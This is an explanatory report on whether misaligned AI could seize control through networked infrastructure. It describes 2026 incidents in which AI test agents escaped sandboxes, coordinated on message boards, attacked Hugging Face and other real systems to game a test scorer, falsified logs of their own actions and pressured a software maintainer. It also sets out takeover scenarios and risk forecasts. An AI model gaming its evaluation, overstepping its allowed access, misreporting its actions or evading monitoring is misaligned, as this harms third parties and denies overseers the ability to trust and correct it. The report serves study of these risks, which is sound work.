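# Whether misaligned AI could act through connected infrastructure, and how soon

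## What losing control through connected systems means

In AI safety, loss of control is when AI systems act outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through enormous effort or sacrifice, or not at all. This could happen through computer networks if a capable AI system gained access to servers, online services or industrial equipment that nobody meant it to use, and used them for goals nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen, how far it could go, and when. Some expect the danger within months or a few years, some within about twenty years, and some much later or never.

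The worry grew out of arguments about machines that did not yet exist. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different aims would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation, because these help with almost any aim. Researchers call these instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on both arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought hacking would be one of the most important abilities, since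 it could let a confined system get out and seize computing power over the internet.

### The definition and its three conditions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that ignores an instruction does not meet this definition if the user can simply end the session. The 2025 edition used the wording "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 definition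 includes those cases.

Other bodies set the bar lower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that could include a model that cheats on a test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body set up by the UN General Assembly, uses a similar definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the announcement of its first brief. It defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Because these definitions differ from stricter ones, two people can agree on every fact of an event and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. The term "loss-of-control incident" avoids some of this confusion. It means an event in which AI agents act outside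 what their operators permitted, even if people soon stop them. An agent is an AI model that carries out many steps towards a task, using tools such as a computer or the internet, and a swarm is many agents running at once and working together.

For loss of control in the full sense, Bengio and colleagues list three conditions, and all of them have to hold.

The system must first be capable enough. Experts do not agree on the exact mix of abilities this requires, but they usually include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, evading monitoring, and copying itself to other machines. Another is situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as recognising that it is being tested. A system would need to combine several of these abilities in sequence over a long period in the real world, where things go wrong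 in ways that laboratory exercises leave out.

The system must also have a propensity to use those abilities against human control. Somebody might instruct it to, but the more common concern is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment need not involve malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A related failure is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the scorer's designers did not want. Reward hacking and situational awareness both make tests of propensity unreliable.

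The last condition is a setting that lets the system act. Bengio and colleagues break this down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what its operators have authorised it to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with a cloud account might run on the same model, but only the agent can start up new computers. People control this condition more directly than the others, but competition pushes them to relax it because limits on access take time to build and make an agent less useful.

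### The verdict of February 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratories, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one study, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. A model in the same study copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the chance. Models still could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in realistic conditions, such as passing the identity checks for a cloud account, and agents tended to lose track of long tasks. However, the length of task they could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

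The authors reported that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

That verdict predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants, repeated the judgement that capabilities were insufficient when it was published in July. But it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for that judgement, and the meeting took place in May, so it is weak evidence about whether the judgement still held after the summer.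 By September, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all been present together in a real system.

Bengio's statement is compatible with the February verdict because the three conditions come in degrees. All three can be strong enough to cause an incident without being strong enough to make recovery extremely costly, and in this case people did stop the activity. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but its members refuse to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

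### Misuse, malfunction and gradual surrender

Three neighbouring problems can look like this one from the outside.

If a criminal uses AI agents to break into a bank and the agents do as they are told, that is human misuse rather than loss of control, however bad the result. The distinction is less clear when a person deliberately releases an agent and keeps no way to call it back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues count that as a possible route to loss of control, and they point to existing projects in which agents earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Control depends on whether anyone can still direct or stop the system, even if a person chose to release it.

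Software that shuts down a substation because of a faulty sensor reading is malfunctioning, but it has no objective that conflicts with its operators' wishes. Stix and colleagues call failures without misalignment "pure malfunctions" and argue that these could also set off a loss of control once AI systems have enough access and authority, even if researchers had solved alignment completely. Engineers therefore have good reason to care about both. The dispute over misaligned goals, though, concerns systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, because such a system may find a way around an obstacle that would have stopped an ordinary fault.

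It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred, and people disagree about which cause to emphasize. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the summer's breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it should have looked to corporate oversight and liability. Both diagnoses can be true of one event, because a company can fail to restrict access to a system and an agent can use that access to pursue something nobody asked for.

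The last related concept is passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. This can happen without any AI system resisting control, if officials, managers and investors each find it convenient to rely on AI and after some years nobody has the skill or authority to overrule it. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine the measures meant to constrain them. The February report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind, while the Singapore Consensus covers both. This report is about the active kind, but the passive kind contributes to it, because delegating decisions to AI tends to give it wider access and permissions.

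### Degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues wanted a scale that officials could use, so they reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They then sorted possible events into three degrees of loss of control.

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to make no changes.
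- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is total and permanent. The clearest example is human extinction.

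Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 United States government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. The least costly of their 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion. Eight of the 12 fell in the bounded range, and the other four end in extinction. The bounded eight include both scenarios that end in disrupted infrastructure and the only one that ends as a cybersecurity incident, so the concrete literature on network harms is mostly about disasters that people survive and repair.

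Stix and colleagues describe two dimensions in their scale, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they use the same dollar estimate for both. The scale therefore can't properly place an event that has cost little so far but would be very hard to undo. A rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI model running without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for it, could be such an event, since it might do no visible damage for months. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they write that loss of control can happen gradually and that people may struggle to say when it happened.

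The scale also has no clear place for takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people who can no longer remove them. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain. Takeover would have to be permanent or nearly so, unlike control over many computers, which their owners may be able to switch off, disconnect or replace.

### Three layers of connected infrastructure

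Connected infrastructure means the computers, cloud services and industrial equipment reachable over a network. It helps to divide it into three layers, because access to one does not bring access to the others, and each would give a misaligned system something different.

The first layer is computing power and the cloud accounts through which people rent it. A trained model is a set of files that is easy to copy, but running a large one requires specialised chips with a lot of memory. Most of those chips are in data centres, where somebody pays the bill and can look at what is running. Whether a rogue deployment could last depends heavily on this layer.

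The second is ordinary online services and devices: email, payment systems, code repositories, office networks, phones, home routers and cameras. They are numerous, and many of their owners maintain them poorly. Criminals have long assembled such devices into botnets, large sets of compromised machines controlled together without their owners' consent. A home camera cannot run a frontier model, so a botnet would not by itself give an AI system somewhere new to run, but it could extend the system's reach and let it disrupt other people's services. Access to accounts and payments could give the system money and influence over people.

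The third layer is operational technology, the computers that run physical processes in power, water and manufacturing. A wrong command here can injure people or leave a city without electricity, so most of the gravest infrastructure scenarios end at this layer. General knowledge of computers helps least here because equipment differs from site to site, and many sites have mechanical safety devices and staff who can run part of the process by hand. An intruder in a power company's email system would still have more to do before controlling its generators.

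### What the dates refer to

"Near-term" means within about five years, or by about the end of 2031. The twenty-year horizon runs to about 2046. "Distant" covers anything later, and the view that the danger will never come.

A forecast also needs to specify the event it predicts, since loss-of-control incidents have already happened. Someone who expects bounded loss of control by 2031 may seem to disagree with someone who expects no takeover before 2046, even though they may hold the same view. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, contains no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control.

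## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents in tests and training at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute acted on outside websites and computer systems in ways nobody had authorised. The July incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face was the largest and best documented.

Most of the evidence about what happened comes from three documents published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). When the investigators write that an agent believed or wanted something, they are relying on its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a task.

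### The test and the models

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent is given a piece of software and one specific weakness in it, and has to use that weakness to retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, that proves it got in. OpenAI runs the test to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs, so the company had switched off some of the protections that its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

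According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs, by accident, cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or about 22%. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring would have accepted a flag that an agent obtained another way. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

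About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. (OpenAI calls it IM1 and METR calls it HPIM.) OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. The other 5% ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

### From the first notes to the attack

The problem began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent kept looking for a workaround, and tried and failed to get onto the internet. On 12 May another agent left a note on an internal software service, asking any agent that had a certain missing file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May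 some agents had reached the internet.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. In late May, one internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a full outage of the software service. Over the next two days OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the gaps it knew about. It also rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or what it meant. The company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

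The new runs involved at least tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them set up message boards again, and within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and METR estimates that about 700 took part.

Many of the 1,200 agents were not on the board when the attack happened, so those numbers don't show that a large minority held back. Among 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, METR found that more than 90% joined in. However, the 1,200 were a small fraction of all the agents OpenAI had launched. The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board, often because they were stuck on an impossible task, so it is not the rate at which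 the model attacks other companies in general.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automated scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag and fail any agent that had cheated. METR infers that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

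OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions online, which it names as a primary driver. The two accounts overlap, though, because OpenAI also describes agents that were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, and it attributes this to their reasoning about the scorer. The search for solutions probably explains how agents first reached outside websites, while worry about the scorer better explains why hundreds of them kept going. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

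The behavior described so far is reward hacking on an unusually large scale. Investigators were more surprised by how much some agents would do for the group. According to METR, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information, and some of these volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little working budget left and pressing them to take part. OpenAI found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, credentials and information because the group might need them. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

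This looks something like the instrumental goals Omohundro described in 2008, since such access is useful for many purposes. A more mundane explanation is that the agents may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to persist and, in some settings, to work with other agents. A researcher raised this possibility with METR, but testing it was outside the scope of the investigation.

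The agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found that many also recognised it as unethical. One stopped over this concern, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others left the board and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The group was also less organised than the word "swarm" suggests, as agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, mostly in small trials, so investigators could not fully trust those records.

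### The damage, and how it ended

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator control of some of its systems, according to OpenAI. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data to public pages. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a release. Along the way, they broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on another service that OpenAI does not name. From 13 to 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a cluster there. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

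Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they matched credentials the agents had collected to ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had gone about a week without knowing its agents were responsible.

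The activity ended in stages. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out most of the rest a day later. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the research model's family except for one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It later paused some training of newer models as well.

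Accounts differ on how long the incident lasted because they start counting from different points. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR closely examined about a week of activity, from 7 to 13 July. Ten weeks passed between the first note to another agent, on 12 May, and the shutdown of the tests.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But this is the company's own estimate, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It is also unclear what staff would have done with the alert, given that they let the run continue on 27 June.

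### The outside investigation and its limits

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the independent investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August with more data.

They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and a copy of the main message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the study period and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the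 text notes it.

The agreed scope left out much, including the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and how well its safeguards had worked. Within that scope, METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case of them lying but was not confident that it would have caught one. The dates and the rough scale are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents did, many of which nobody had time to check in full.

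METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford argues in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal notes in the same article that groups like METR have access only at the company's discretion. OpenAI is the main source for events outside the period METR investigated. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings on these events, but METR did not check them.

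### The public wiki and RubyGems

In early September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that another set of agents had been using DseWiki in much the same way. DseWiki is a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. Agents used its pages to trade test answers and tips on cheating and avoiding human monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers thought these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and that they had permission to use the web, so they had no sandbox to escape from. Further searching turned up agent activity on 12 more websites.

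Nolan reports that the wiki episode lasted roughly two months and involved more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports six weeks and 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. The durations may differ because the two accounts use different end dates. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison gives a timeline in which activity falls to zero on 22 June and resumes briefly on 1 and 2 July. The counts may also differ because edits and messages are different units.

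When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company called it a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and said the industry has no standard for reporting such events.

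A week later, three of the same researchers connected OpenAI to an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. The attack had puzzled security companies since May. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, count more than 2,000 packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages as malicious. The agents seem to have been collecting public documents from UK local government websites. They also tried to steal other users' access keys, and the researchers do not know whether the agents succeeded.

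The packages probably came from OpenAI's agents, but this is not certain. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, but anyone can choose a name, and signs that an AI model wrote the packages do not show whose model it was. Willison (2026) found it more convincing that the agents were fetching similar material in a similar way to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

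### Three Anthropic models

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic found signs that its Claude models had reached the internet during cyber tests and stopped all such tests the same day. Willison (2026) reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents across six of them, the earliest in April. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

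The three models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that each was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, the same general kind of test as ExploitGym, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reported that two of the organisations had not noticed.

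CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports Anthropic's explanation that the models were not trying to escape or pursue aims of their own. In one run, Claude took its surroundings for a simulation, realised partway through that the target was real, and stopped. This is more reassuring than the OpenAI case, in which agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and kept going. Six runs out of 141,006 is also a very low rate, but the total may include many runs without a connection, so it is weak evidence of how the models behave when they have one.

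### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident days after OpenAI's disclosure and published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran several models on two of its cyber challenges, for a total of 122 attempts. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to test the limits of the models' abilities. It had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the institute's technical report.

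In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes the most striking case, in which agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute knows of no harm. Staff noticed the activity on 28 July, began investigating within the hour and ended the tests.

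### What the incidents have in common

The confirmed incidents all happened in developers' or evaluators' own tests and training. In the cyber tests, people had deliberately switched off safeguards that ordinary users' versions have. The agents were apparently trying to complete or pass tasks that people had given them, using methods nobody had approved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to get past controls that OpenAI had put in place to keep them offline. The wiki agents and the ones in the UK test were allowed on the web, and Anthropic's were connected by mistake. These differences in barriers matter to the dispute over whether the incidents were ordinary security failures.

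No one has reported an agent keeping its access after its operators understood what was happening and shut everything down. When operators had discovered only part of the activity, it resumed. About two days after OpenAI's clean-up of 5 and 6 July, agents were back online and in contact with one another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. RubyGems reported on 13 May that the flood of packages was over, but a few more arrived in late May and another 83 on 18 June. OpenAI was able to carry out the final shutdown because it still controlled the machines its models ran on. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes a model copying itself to computers elsewhere.

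There are no reports of physical damage. The known targets were websites, code repositories, data servers and user accounts, and there is no evidence that agents reached power, water or manufacturing equipment.

A long-range aim is harder to rule out. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and the plans ran for days and were aimed at getting a better test score. Kitts and colleagues could not read the agents' reasoning in the RubyGems case, and they write that they do not know why the agents chose that strategy. METR's terms excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The agents came closest to a broader ambition at OpenAI, where they gathered access for the group. As far as the published reasoning shows, the group wanted that access to cheat on a test.

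## The case that the danger is months or a few years away

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did limited damage, and their published reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to get a better test score. Some researchers and executives still saw the attack as a sign that a much worse loss of control could be close. They think the damage stayed small largely because the agents were not capable of more, and they expect agents to become more capable within months or a few years.

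### Amodei's botnet warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026.

1. Agents have already behaved in dangerously misaligned ways. Amodei describes the July swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He thinks it would be a mistake to see this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.
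2. AI capabilities are rising drastically faster than before. Amodei dates the change to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is close to what Good described in 1965.
3. A swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could therefore do catastrophic damage. Amodei's worry is that, within 6 to 12 months of his writing, a swarm like this could be able to seize the whole internet and hold it through a lasting botnet. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks the damage would keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

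Counting from the essay's publication, the window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei wrote "could", called the forecast a worry and gave no probability. He was also estimating when a swarm might have this ability. A swarm could have it and never use it, so if none had used it by September 2027, that would not by itself prove him wrong. Some news coverage blurred this distinction. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quoted the sentence in full but summarised it as a warning that rogue swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months.

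Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would far exceed $30 billion, the lowest cost that Stix and colleagues estimated for any scenario, and would probably count as bounded loss of control on their scale. It is also less than 1% of the world's annual economic output. The part of Amodei's warning that comes with a date therefore describes a disaster that humanity would survive and could probably recover from.

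Amodei had been more cautious in January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He already thought that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies, might be only one or two years away. In a later essay, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had exposed serious cybersecurity risks, he wrote that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". By September he could cite a real case of misaligned conduct and signs of faster progress. It counts in his favour that he had said in advance what sort of evidence would persuade him, although he also decided for himself that it had arrived.

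### Cotra's route through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, worries about a swarm of AI agents that might never need to leave the company that built it. In a personal essay published the same week as METR's report, she wrote that she had at first wrongly assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to get the answers to their tasks. The scale of their cooperation and their focus on the scorer surprised her.

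Cotra compared the attack with the reward hacks that were public knowledge six months earlier, which typically involved one agent changing a test or finding an answer file. Judged against those, she felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of that size, in how many agents cooperate, how ambitious their goals are and how much they deceive people, could start a longer process:

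1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They draw newer and more capable models into the swarm, try to make those models loyal to it, and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the swarm controls the company's operations and the development of future models.
4. Governments and militaries come to depend on those models, which could make it possible for the swarm to seize power by force.

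Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She gives no dates for the other steps and says only that the full sequence seems plausible. Some readers seem to have thought she was predicting a takeover within six months, and she added a fuller explanation a few days later.

A swarm inside an AI company would already be running on suitable chips at the company's expense, whereas most devices hijacked for a botnet could not run a large model. The later steps also depend on staff continuing to supply computing power and delegate work because the models are useful, much as in passive loss of control. That would spare the swarm a lot of effort, but it would also give people a long time to discover what was happening.

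Cotra is not sure there will be another warning as clear as this one. The agents in July focused on the automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts still contained false records of an agent's actions, but these were fairly easy to spot. A swarm that set out to deceive human investigators might leave much less evidence.

### Estimates for the coming year

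Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, describes a scenario that combines the two routes. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a rogue swarm of AIs gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take control of internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

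In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down.

If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, dividing the risk of more than 10% by the one in three chance of superintelligence gives a better than 30% chance that superintelligence, once built, would lead to takeover before the year was out. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate is not limited to one year.

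The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a higher number for a broader event. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes his estimate of a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will stop people going about life normally within a year, whether through death, enslavement, or collateral damage such as a major war. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, gave no probability but wrote that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, according to *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026).

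All of these forecasts assume that AI may far surpass people very soon, and well-informed people disagree about that. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%.

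### Hubinger's ten years

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's resignation post in a reply. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is over 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and did not spell out how extinction would happen.

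The decade runs to September 2036, well past the five years that count as near-term, and the estimate does not break the risk down by year. The risk is probably not spread evenly, at about 1% a year, because Hubinger's fear concerns future systems that can improve themselves, and the risk would jump when somebody built them. His estimate also includes extinction by routes other than computer networks, such as an engineered disease.

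Christiano's figure of roughly 10% is for a single year, but it covers takeover, which people might survive. Both figures are personal judgements, not results from a formal model or a count of past cases, so they can't show that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

### An outcome without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone, though they don't think the date can be predicted. Developers using those methods cannot reliably choose the goals such a system ends up with, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not stop it once it existed.

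In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares separate easy predictions from hard ones. They give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. When he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They think the timing of dangerous AI is similarly hard to predict. It might take another ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and they think people should act without waiting to find out.

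People who think the danger is near also point out that AI progress keeps surprising forecasters. In 2021, users of the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later their estimate was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

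Those were large errors, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose cases in which progress came faster than forecast. Insiders have also expected progress sooner than it came. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

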